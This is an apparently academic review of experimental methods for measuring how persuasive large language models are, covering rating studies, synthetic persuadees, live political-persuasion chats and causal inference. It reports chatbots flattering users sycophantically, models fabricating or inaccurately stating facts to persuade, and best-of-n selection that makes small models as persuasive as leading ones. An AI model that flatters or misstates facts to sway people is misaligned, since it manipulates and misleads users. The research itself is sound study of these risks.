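The revised version of *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues) classes ratings of effectiveness as proxy indicators, separate from direct outcomes such as a changed belief or a choice. Ratings can differ from these outcomes even when the rater does not already agree with the message. An opponent of the traffic charge may rate a leaflet highly because it is well written, yet keep her view. Other raters give a leaflet a high rating because they think it would persuade people less informed than themselves. Conversely,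 a dull leaflet that mentions one unfamiliar fact might get poor ratings and still change some minds.

Researchers often want ratings simply to choose between two messages. For that, the higher-rated message only needs to be the more persuasive one. In *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of pairs. A coin toss would be right half the time, so using the ratings would prevent about eight mistakes per 100 choices.

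Part of the shortfall arises because even perfect ratings would not have matched every result. Some pairs must have contained two messages with nearly equal effects, and the experiments that measured those effects had chance errors. Ratings may do better when one message is plainly bad. The messages O'Keefe reviewed predate current language models, but fluent models make the problem harder, if anything, because a researcher comparing their outputs is usually choosing between competent texts.

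### Reading advice given to someone else

Researchers can also test whether a transcript persuades its readers by asking for their own opinions on the issue, rather than how convincing they found the text. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) did this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, one of the earliest experiments with ChatGPT. They repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then gave 767 Americans one of two well-known dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, someone can save them by diverting the trolley towards one person, and in the other by pushing one person into its path. Before judging, each participant read a transcript with one of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers told some participants that the answer came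 from a chatbot and others that it came from a moral adviser.

Participants' judgements leaned towards the advice they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Because participants were randomly assigned their advice, this is evidence that it influenced real people. The study compared people who had read opposite advice, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of both texts and will normally be larger than the effect of either one alone.

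The experiment is closer to the fixed-message design than to a conversation, because the participants had not asked for advice and could not question it. Someone who brings her own moral problem to a chatbot may be more open to the answer because she wants one, or less open because she has already thought about the problem for weeks. The topic probably also made participants easier to persuade, since few people have a practised answer to a trolley dilemma and nothing in their lives depends on it.

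The experiment also matters for every design in which people report on their own persuasion. Afterwards, 80% of participants said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they believed they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read. If people can't tell whether a text has just influenced them, they probably can't say reliably whether a robot would have convinced them in a situation they have never been in.

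### Imagined conflicts and real ones

Researchers can check an imagined scenario by also running a live version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which studied sycophantic chatbots, meaning ones that tend to assure users they are in the right. Their two experiments had 1,604 participants in total. In the imagined version, participants put themselves in the place of someone in a conflict with another person and read a chatbot's response, which either took their side or did not. In the live version, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was or was not sycophantic.

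In both versions, people who got the flattering responses were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its responses as better and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues analyzed the responses and found that the flattering ones mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to raise that person's point of view. This may explain the effect, but they treat the analysis as exploratory.

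The two versions agree, which is good evidence that imagined scenarios can show the direction of an effect correctly. This is weaker evidence about the effect's size, because the versions differ in more than whether the conversation was live. Everyone who imagines a given conflict starts from the same facts, whereas real conflicts range from a late reply to a broken friendship. People who imagine a quarrel are also not angry with anyone, and they can easily say they would apologise because they have no real apology to make. Any of these differences could change the measured effect size. Both versions also measure only what people say they are willing to do, which often differs from what they later do.

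The study also illustrates a danger in choosing chatbots by user ratings, because the version that users rated more highly left them less willing to reconcile.

### From a rating to a choice

In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues (2026), who also ran the physiotherapy study, report an experiment from April and May 2025 in which participants talked to the chatbot themselves. The scenarios no longer involved a patient, and participants instead made three imaginary decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment. In the fitness task, they divided six hours of training between cardio, strength and flexibility. They then chatted with "Charlie", an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and shown as a small humanoid robot, which was instructed to promote whichever option they had given the least time. Afterwards they could divide the hours again.

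The researchers measured how much of the possible increase each participant had made:

**persuasion effectiveness = (final allocation − initial allocation) ÷ (maximum − initial allocation)**

Someone who moved from one hour of flexibility training to five, out of a possible six, would score (5 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 80%. The average score was 8.6%, which for a person who started at one hour is a shift of 0.43 hours, or about 26 minutes. Participants moved in the direction of Charlie's advice in 45.8% of the conversations.

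This is a better outcome measure than a rating because participants made a choice twice, although the hours and money were imaginary. The 8.6% does not measure persuasion against a group that nobody tried to persuade, because every group met an agent that argued for a change. Some of the shift could have happened without an agent, because Charlie always promoted the option with the lowest first answer. A participant whose first answer was one hour could go up by five but down by only one, so if she answered a little carelessly both times, her second answer would be more likely to rise than to fall. An active control would have shown how large this drift is.

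The drift matters less for the question Vonschallen and colleagues asked, which was again how the agent's information affects its success. All groups share the drift, so it largely cancels out when researchers compare them. An agent with only basic instructions achieved 6.4%, compared with 10.3% for one with a confident, outgoing personality, 11.0% for one with information about the participant and 9.3% for one with details of the options.

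The 27 observers responded most to the robot's personality and not at all to context. In the later experiment, information about the user and about the options (the context) had statistically significant total effects, while personality did not. This difference doesn't show that the observers' ratings picked the wrong feature, because the estimate for personality (0.516 in standardised units) was larger than the one for context (0.397) and almost as large as the one for information about the user (0.537). The personality estimate was less certain, in a sample of 113 people. When the researchers reran the analysis without the ratings of Charlie's body language, the effect of context also narrowly missed significance.

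The two studies also tested different things under the same names. In the physiotherapy dialogues, "context" meant the time of day and general benefits that the model could have listed anyway. In the later experiment, it meant the contents of particular training plans and menus, which the model could not have known. A direct test of the ratings would be to show observers the live chat transcripts and see whether they could identify the conversations in which participants changed most.

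In the later study, participants rated Charlie's messages after each chat, including whether they were convincing. Each participant tended to shift more in the tasks where they had rated the messages more highly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.38. This does not contradict O'Keefe's finding, because ratings and shifts can go together without the message having caused either. For example, a participant who already likes the idea of more flexibility training may both praise the argument for it and add an hour. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a higher-rated message would move the same people further, which is what someone choosing between messages needs to know.

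The researchers faced a similar problem in interpreting a sample of the chats. Conversations in which Charlie gave more compliments had larger shifts and better ratings. But Charlie usually complimented participants when they had agreed with it, so the agreement may have produced the compliments. The scripted dialogues avoided this problem because the patient never agreed to anything.

### Language models in the role of persuadee

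The cheapest variant replaces the human participant with a second language model, so thousands of runs cost little. A program gives this model a profile, such as a 45-year-old nurse from a small town who doubts that climate change is serious, and has it fill in a questionnaire before and after chatting with the persuading model.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared this method with an experiment on people. They wanted to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, such as using less single-use plastic. They first tested seven persuasion strategies in 15,000 synthetic runs, then used the best four in the main study. One asked people to picture their future selves, another appealed to moral duty and social norms, a third gave concrete instructions, and the fourth let the model choose its own approach. The synthetic runs also supported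 using a chatbot that asks for personal details and remembers them.

The main study had 1,129 American adults, 1,129 "simulated" participants whose profiles came from those adults, and 1,200 "synthetic" participants with invented profiles. Each read a fixed statement, talked to a standard chatbot, or talked to a personalised chatbot that spent its first two turns asking about the user. Here are three of the average changes that Doudkin and colleagues report, converted to 0–100 scales.

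| Outcome | Humans | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act in environmentally friendly ways | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

On sustainable consumption, the synthetic participants moved about 15 times as far as the humans, and the simulated ones about eight times as far, so using real profiles narrowed the gap but still left it large. The last row covers participants' existing use of plastic, which a short chat can't alter. The human answers stayed the same, but the models' answers indicated much lower use. Doudkin and colleagues suspect a bias towards socially desirable answers. After generating one side of a conversation about plastic waste, a model may also continue in the role of someone who was persuaded by it.

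Among the human participants, neither chatbot did noticeably better than the fixed statement on most outcomes, and personalisation brought no general gain. The two exceptions were small. The personalised chatbot slightly raised intentions when it asked people to picture their future selves (p = 0.04), and the standard chatbot slightly raised sustainable consumption (p = 0.034), on which the personalised one had no significant effect. The study had nine outcomes and several conditions, so one or two results at this level could easily be due to chance. The fixed statement was itself persuasive, so these comparisons measure what chatting added to reading, rather than the full effect of either.

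Synthetic participants that exaggerated every effect could still help researchers choose the best approach if they ranked the approaches correctly. The evidence is most discouraging on this ranking. Doudkin and colleagues compared synthetic and human results across the four approaches and found a correlation of −0.97 for changes in reported plastic use, meaning that approaches with larger effects on the models tended to have smaller effects on people. The correlations for climate beliefs and policy support after the persuasion were also strongly negative, though not statistically significant. Four approaches are too few to establish that synthetic participants reliably reverse the order, and the human differences were so small that their order may be mostly noise. Still, these results give no reason to trust the ranking from the 15,000 earlier runs.

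Another weakness of that ranking is that a later human experiment cannot reveal a wrongly rejected approach if it tests only the winners. The pre-test eliminated one approach built on social norms alone and another built on scientific information. The moral appeal, one of the four winners in the main study, also drew on norms, but the researchers did not test either eliminated approach on people as a separate strategy. Researchers who screen this way could check for such mistakes by also testing a few randomly chosen rejects on people.

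The precision of large synthetic samples can also mislead. Fifteen thousand runs give a very precise estimate of how one model responds to its instructions, but the narrow confidence interval doesn't measure how far that response is from a person's. Readers should also check which participants an average includes. Some of the paper's analyses pool all three kinds. In the pooled data, for example, the standard chatbot raised belief in climate change by 3.2 points more than the fixed statement did, but two thirds of the participants behind that figure are language models.

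### When a stand-in is the better choice

Some tests do not need a live persuadee. A team building a health chatbot needs to know whether it invents treatments or keeps pushing when someone is ill, and can use scripted patients to find out before real patients use it. In the physiotherapy dialogues, the offer of an adjusted session that might not exist was a fault of this kind. Early screening is safest for such faults because a researcher can recognise them in the text without predicting anyone's reaction. Vonschallen and colleagues also screened their topics with people, testing prewritten messages about five decisions on 51 participants and keeping the three decisions in which the messages had moved people most. This was a sensible way to compare versions of an agent, but it means that their average shift comes from favourable topics.

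Researchers have more control over a scripted dialogue than over a live conversation between a model and a participant. In the live study, Charlie sometimes failed to promote its assigned option, recommended smoothies that were not on the menu and quoted growth forecasts for fictional companies. The researchers excluded 47 of the 160 people who finished, including 27 who had not really interacted with the agent, some because of server problems. The 27 observers of the physiotherapy dialogues all read the same complete texts, and each could compare five versions of the robot. A real patient could not do that, because once one version had persuaded him to go, he would no longer need persuading.

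Stand-ins also let researchers study situations that are rare or that would be unethical to create. Researchers cannot arrange a real trolley dilemma, and they should not send a persuasive robot to a feverish 85-year-old to find out whether it will back off. Stand-ins also avoid milder harms, such as the risk that a participant flattered by a chatbot about a real quarrel might not apologize to a friend.

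## Experiments with live conversation

Researchers can't fix the words of a live conversation in advance, so they instead control who takes part, what instructions the model receives, how long the chat can last and which questions participants answer before and after it.

### From recruitment to debriefing

The three *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025, used the same procedure. The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific and first gave them a short writing test to screen out people who couldn't or wouldn't type the full sentences needed for a written conversation. Those who passed read a consent form saying that they might talk to an AI model, and gave basic details about themselves. A computer then randomly assigned each person a political issue. Participants answered three questions about it on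 0–100 scales and explained their view in a text box.

The computer also randomly chose the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it would receive personal information about the participant. The model received its strategy in its **system prompt**, a set of instructions that comes before the first message and the participant does not see. The most basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others contained instructions to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, argue from the participant's own moral values (moral reframing), or draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing).

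One turn is a message from the participant and the model's reply. Participants had to complete at least two turns, so that everyone who finished had been exposed to some persuasion, and could complete up to ten, a limit that kept the session to a reasonable length. Within that range, they chose how much of the treatment to receive.

After the chat, participants answered the same three questions, explained any change in their answers, rated the conversation and read a debrief explaining the study. Debriefing matters more after a live conversation than after a fixed message, because the model may have told a participant something false that no researcher had seen beforehand.

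The analysis compares second ratings while adjusting for the first:

**second rating = constant + b × first rating + effect × treated + chance error**

"Treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for the control group. The effect is the average difference between treated and control participants who started from the same rating.

### The control group and people who leave

A neutral chat serves as an active control because it cancels out the effects of the time, effort and novelty of talking to a chatbot, which would remain in the result if the control group had no task. It also reduces bias from dropout. Some people dislike chatbots or find typing on a phone tiring, so they leave when a chat begins. If only the treated group has to chat, these people leave that group but stay in the control group, and the two groups no longer differ only by chance. Having both groups chat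 gives these people the same reason to leave either group. A neutral chat can't prevent imbalance from people leaving because of the persuasion itself.

Suppose the city assigns 200 residents to a persuasive chat and 200 to a neutral one, and average support would be 50 in both groups without persuasion. The persuasive chat raises support by 8 points in each of 180 residents but doesn't move the other 20, who are firm opponents with average support of 10. The true average effect is 180 × 8 ÷ 200 = 7.2 points. Now suppose those 20 close the window in annoyance before the second rating. The remaining 180 started at an average of 54.4 and finish at 62.4, so a researcher who compares only the final ratings with the neutral group's 50 would report an effect of 12.4 points.

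The first ratings remove most of this error because they let the researcher see that the remaining residents moved by 8 points. That is still slightly too high, since the 20 people who left were the ones the chat could not move. If she fills in each missing second rating with that person's first rating, she gets 7.2, the correct answer. This works only because the chat had no effect on those 20. If it had made them more hostile to the charge, she would still have counted them as unchanged.

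In the *Levers* experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues filled in the missing answers in this way and reached the same conclusions. Because so few people left, the possible bias is small. If 3.5% of the treated group had left, and all of them would have moved 20 points away from the position the model argued for, an average effect of 9.4 points would fall to about 8.4.

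### What made the *Levers* models persuasive

The average condition in these experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points on the 100-point scale, across 19 models and 707 issue positions. Ten of the positions came from opinion polls and had neither very high nor very low public support. For the other 697, the researchers used GPT-4o to filter polling topics and write further positions, then removed unclear or irrelevant ones by hand. With such a broad set, the result is unlikely to depend on a few topics that are easy to argue.

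Hackenburg and colleagues' main interest was in what raises or lowers the effect. The gains below are in points on the same scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
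| The same selection of replies (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, as far as anyone outside the company knows, but differed in post-training, the further training developers use to shape a model's behavior. This difference had a larger effect on persuasion than the 3.19-point gain the researchers forecast for a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the largest they tested.

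The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the shift produced by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a system about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the previous year. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not significantly increase the shift.

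Using personal information produced a statistically clear gain, but no method the researchers tried raised it above 1 point. This is surprising, given how often people worry about tailored propaganda. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these techniques may still work when people use them, for instance if participants see an AI as less able to empathise.

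Factual claims seem to account for much of the pattern. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. But 62% of this model's claims were accurate under the facts prompt, compared with 78% under the others. These accuracy figures come from an automated check whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

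False claims do not appear to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than with the ordinary facts prompt. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment on fixed messages, by contrast, the most persuasive of four prompts was the one that let the model make things up. The *Levers* comparison is the better test of whether falsehood persuades, because both of its prompts asked for plenty of information.

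Finally, the researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training could produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. They chose the best combinations using one part of the data and measured their effects on another, so the selection did not inflate the estimate. Participants were not a representative sample of the British public, but weighting the data by age, sex and education made no material difference.

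### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions on an arbitrary policy may be easier to shift than a choice between two famous politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether language models could shift such choices during three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). They named the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, then chatted for three rounds with a model that argued for one of the two candidates.

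Every participant talked to an advocate, so there was no neutral group. The researchers relied on the fact that the two groups were pushed in opposite directions. Suppose something unrelated to the arguments moves everyone *d* points towards Trump during the session. If the pro-Trump model moves people *T* points and the pro-Harris model moves them *H* points, then:

**difference between groups = (T + d) − (−H + d) = T + H**

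Comparing the two groups cancels out the drift, but it adds together the effects of the two chats. For example, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after the pro-Harris chat. The estimated difference between the groups was larger, at 3.06 percentage points, because it also includes any movement away from Harris in the other group. Readers need to know which figure a paper is quoting. The design also doesn't remove demand effects, since participants who want to please the researcher would move towards whichever candidate the model favoured.

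On the preference scale, the American effect was about 2.9 points. It was larger among people who initially preferred the other candidate. In conversations about policy, for example, the pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters by about 3.9 points. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points, according to a summary of the paper. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, a model arguing in favour moved strong opponents by nearly 15 points, although that analysis included only 99 of them.

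Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This explanation fits the fixed-message experiments, where articles about unfamiliar claims had much larger effects than messages about well-known policies. One of the journal's referees suspected differences in research design might also have contributed.

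The published peer-review file contains several other objections, some of which led to new experiments. The researchers added the Canadian and Polish studies during review. One referee called the original instructions contrived because the researchers had carefully written them to be persuasive. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who signed their review, made a related point about the finding that the models persuaded through polite, factual argument. The instructions had told the models to be positive, respectful and fact-based, so the models may just have been following those instructions.

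In Poland, Lin and colleagues had one group talk to a model that was given no advice on how to persuade. Its effect was 1.82 points lower than with the full instructions (95% interval from 6.31 lower to 2.68 higher). The difference was not significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit from the full instructions. The model used largely the same strategies without the advice, though it told fewer stories, so these models seem to argue politely and with facts by default.

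The researchers also told models to avoid one persuasive strategy at a time. Telling the Polish model not to personalise its arguments made no significant difference. Telling models not to use facts or evidence reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. A referee found this last prompt confusing, because it also banned "rationality" and "critical thinking" and asked the model to discuss a candidate's qualifications without specifics. The objection is a good one. The prompt removed reasoning as well as facts, so the drop shows that the two together matter, but it can't be attributed to facts alone.

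Dropout was another concern, because 151 of the 2,457 Americans who completed the first questions did not finish. The software saved only complete conversations, so nobody can tell when they left. Lin and colleagues found that people were about equally likely to leave whichever candidate the model supported, which protects the comparison between the groups. But both groups may have lost people who dislike having a model try to persuade them, and the results would then apply only to people willing to have such a conversation.

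Other objections concerned how to interpret the ratings. Nai and Vargiu noted that a rating of 50 could come from someone who likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. Another referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a scale would matter in an election. In response, the researchers cited their results on vote choice, including shifts of roughly 10 percentage points among Canadians and Poles who had not initially supported the model's candidate. They accepted that people who sign up for surveys and agree to chat with an AI may be easier to persuade than other voters, and that a campaign would struggle to get voters who oppose it to start such a conversation.

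### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Live conversation also lets researchers compare a model directly with a human persuader. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used debates to do this. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question against either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details about the person they faced. Participants had to argue as well as listen, and arguing can itself affect what a person thinks.

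The humans in that experiment were ordinary online participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought more persuasive people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their Studies 1 to 3 covered ten British policy positions. Persuaders logged in during set four-hour periods, and a computer assigned each arriving persuadee to a human, an AI persuader or a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human. They disabled copying and pasting to prevent people from submitting AI-written text, and prompted the models to use facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

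The table shows each human group's effect compared with the neutral chat, and how far the AI models were ahead, both in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice chats | 8.3 | 4.6 |
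| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders appear to have been skilled and motivated. The selected laypeople were the top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions everyone would argue, and could win up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

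The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in Studies 1 and 2. Among persuadees who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

In Study 2, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee and what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

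The table understates how much coaching narrowed the gap between elite debaters and AI models. The AI models' 4.6-point lead comes from comparing the debaters with the models from all three studies combined. Compared with only the models in their own study, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 after it.

Between 4% and 5% of matched persuadees left before giving a final rating, and in the first two studies they left human persuaders more often than AI ones. They may have left partly because each human reply took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to check how much this uneven dropout could affect the results. The method discards the highest ratings from the group that kept more people until both groups have lost the same share, then does the same with the lowest ratings instead. The AI models remained more persuasive in both cases.

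The first version of the paper, from June 2026, was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The revised title adds "in text-based dialogue", an important limit. Competitive debaters and canvassers built their skills by speaking, but here they had to type to strangers. They couldn't use their voice or presence, as a canvasser can on a doorstep, and they had no existing relationship with the person, as a doctor or friend would. The models won in the medium that suits them best, which political campaigns and scammers also use heavily.

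### Holding the AI to human speed

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this difference in length and speed explained the models' lead, the researchers added a constrained AI to Study 2. Its messages were about as long as the debaters' and arrived after a similar delay.

The delay was easy to impose, but models don't reliably obey an instruction to write 51 words. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day so that the average would come out right by the end:

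**next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)**

*E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the planned sample collected and *M* is the model's average so far. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The constrained messages averaged 55 words.

Under this constraint, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one.

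That second comparison isolates a mechanism. Humans and models differ in many ways, including what they know, how polite they are and how they build an argument, and any of these could explain a gap between them. The constrained and unconstrained AIs, by contrast, were the same kind of system and argued for the same positions with the same general strategy, and a computer randomly assigned people to one or the other. The 4.2-point difference must therefore result from the limits on length and speed, or from something those limits changed.

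The constraints reduced the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuadees also rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell by nearly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. These results support the idea that the models are more persuasive because they supply more information.

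The support is still indirect, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Length and delay also changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A long message that arrives instantly contains more facts, but it may also impress people with its fluency or leave them little time to think of objections. Adding two groups, one with long, delayed messages and one with short, instant ones, would separate the effects of length and delay.

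The constrained AI was also matched to the debaters on the length of each message, not of the whole conversation. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. Multiplying turns by average message length gives roughly 350 words for the AI and 280 for the debaters, so the AI wrote about a quarter more text when it tied with them. The debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per word, though persuadees who were easier to convince may also have chosen to stay longer.

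### What the design gains and what it costs

A live conversation lets the model answer objections and makes participants read closely enough to write a reply. In the expert comparison, the median conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes, much longer than most people would spend on a leaflet.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from adaptation. Personal information added little in the *Levers* experiments, and the Polish model did about as well when it had to make arguments for a general audience. But both results concern tailoring arguments to a person, and a model that doesn't do this can still adapt by answering direct questions. Conversation may help because the model can supply far more information than it could in one message, and can do so when the participant is ready to read it.

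Because the model responds to each participant, no two participants receive the same treatment. Other researchers can reuse the model, the system prompt and the rules of the chat, but they can't reproduce the conversations, and often they can't read them either. The expert comparison was published with 24 example transcripts. The researchers withheld the rest because the conversations often contained personal data and others could use them to train persuasive models.

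Companies change their commercial models, and once they withdraw a version, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Versions with the same name can also differ in how much they persuade. In the *Levers* experiments, two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart moved people by 8.62 and 11.76 points. Researchers who report only that they used "GPT-4o" therefore leave out a detail that can matter more than most of the factors they might be testing.

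Results also depend on the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade less when they use deep canvassing, but they tested only how certain models carried out one written description of it. A better description might have made the models more persuasive. Testing several prompts, as the researchers did for persuasion in general, shows how much a result varies with the instructions, but most live experiments have used only one or two.

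Assigning the topic is also artificial. People who open a chatbot to plan a holiday haven't agreed to discuss road pricing, and those who do ask about it probably have a reason. *Levers* assigned each participant an issue at random, and many may never have thought about theirs. Lin and colleagues let people name the issue they cared about most, which is closer to how a voter might start a real conversation. They acknowledge that assigning topics might have produced larger effects, since persuasion varied considerably by topic.

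## What random assignment to a conversation can and cannot show

In a live conversation, the chatbot responds to what participants write, so its messages depend partly on who they are. Fresh and Shin (2026) argue in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that random assignment still supports claims about the effect of the prompt, but often not about the effect of the conversation's content.

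Their main example is a researcher who wants to know whether uncivil political conversation changes people's views of democratic institutions. She randomly assigns some participants to a chatbot instructed to be confrontational. One is a 40-year-old therapist and another is a 22-year-old internet troll. The chatbot opens both conversations the same way. The therapist's replies soon make it less confrontational, so an outside observer would rate that conversation as fairly civil. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange escalates.

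Both participants belong to the "uncivil" group, but only the troll had an uncivil conversation. If the researcher ignores the assigned groups and compares people whose conversations were hostile with people whose conversations were polite, she will partly be comparing trolls with therapists, who may well have held different views of democracy before the experiment began.

### The parts of a conversation

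Fresh and Shin use a few symbols to separate things that researchers often treat as one. In the city's traffic-charge experiment, they would stand for the following:

- *Z*, the assignment, is the condition that the computer draws for a resident, such as a persuasive or a neutral chat.
- *π*, the policy, is the set of rules that produces the chatbot's messages, including the model, its system prompt and its settings.
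- *H*, the history, is everything that both sides have written before the chatbot's next message.
- *C*, the realised conversation, is the full exchange as it happened.
- *U* stands for the traits that the resident brings, such as curiosity or hostility, which the researcher may not observe.

The policy turns the history into the chatbot's next message, and the resident's reply then becomes part of the history. Her traits therefore matter in two ways:

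**traits → her replies → history → the chatbot's next message**

**traits → her opinion afterwards**

Random assignment makes the assignment, *Z*, unrelated to the resident's traits, *U*, because the computer ignores those traits. It can't do the same for the conversation, *C*, because the resident's traits helped to produce it. A researcher's conclusions therefore depend on which part of this process she is studying.

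| Effect of | Question for the city | What has to vary at random |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Does a persuasive chat raise support more than a neutral one? | The condition |
| Opening message | Is it better to open with clean air or with bus fares? | The first message |
| Policy | Would another prompt or model do better? | The rules behind the messages |
| One later message | At this point in the chat, would an exemption work better than a statistic? | The next message, given the history |
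| A feature | Do more factual claims raise support? | The feature, separately from whatever comes with it |
| The whole conversation | Would she have moved further in her neighbour's conversation? | The entire exchange |

### What the usual experiment identifies

A researcher can estimate the effect of assignment by comparing the groups' averages, without knowing what anyone said. She has to assign people at random and assume that each condition is well defined and that one participant's assignment doesn't affect another's answers. The second assumption would fail if participants discussed their chats with each other.

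This estimate averages over everyone in the group, including the therapist. If the confrontational chatbot barely changes views of democracy, incivility may have little effect, or many participants may have made the chatbot less confrontational.

Estimating the effect of a policy also requires assuming that the rules stay the same throughout the study and don't depend on earlier participants. This assumption fails if a company updates its model halfway through, or if a chatbot with a memory learns which arguments worked on the first hundred residents and uses them on the next hundred. Even a stable policy can produce different messages from the same conversation history, so its effect is an average over many possible conversations. That average can help a campaign choose between two systems, but it can't show which part of the better system made it more persuasive.

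An opening message is easier to study than any later one because the participant hasn't written anything yet. If the computer chooses the opening at random and the model's policy stays the same, the difference in outcomes is the effect of the opening, including all the later replies it leads to. This advantage is lost if the participant writes first, as people usually do with a chatbot, because the model's first message is then a response to the participant. As with any fixed text, a rude opening may also differ from a polite one in ways other than rudeness.

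### Changing one later message

Suppose a resident has just told the chatbot that she works nights, and a researcher wants to know whether offering her an exemption after 10 p.m. would persuade her more than citing a study of traffic in another city. The researcher can't learn this by comparing residents who were offered an exemption with residents who were given the study, because the chatbot offers exemptions mainly to people who have raised an objection.

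Fresh and Shin set out what a valid comparison requires. Among conversations with the same history, the choice of the next message must be unrelated to how the participant would respond to it. Each message must also have some chance of following that history. If a civil chatbot never insults someone who has been polite for six turns, the transcripts can't show what an insult would have done. Finally, the message must mean the same thing in the conversations the researcher compares. "I understand your concern" may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after several dismissive replies.

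Fresh and Shin doubt that the first of these conditions holds in practice, because traits such as hostility may influence both the next message and the outcome, even among people with the same recorded history. This objection is stronger for studies of human persuaders than for studies of chatbots. A canvasser can hear hesitation in someone's voice, but a text chatbot has no information about the participant beyond the transcript and whatever its prompt contains. As Fresh and Shin's own definition of a policy implies, the chatbot is equally likely to send a given message to either of two participants with identical histories and prompts.

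In practice, hardly any conversations have identical histories after a turn or two. Researchers have to group similar histories, perhaps by topic or civility, and in doing so may leave out the remark that the chatbot was answering.

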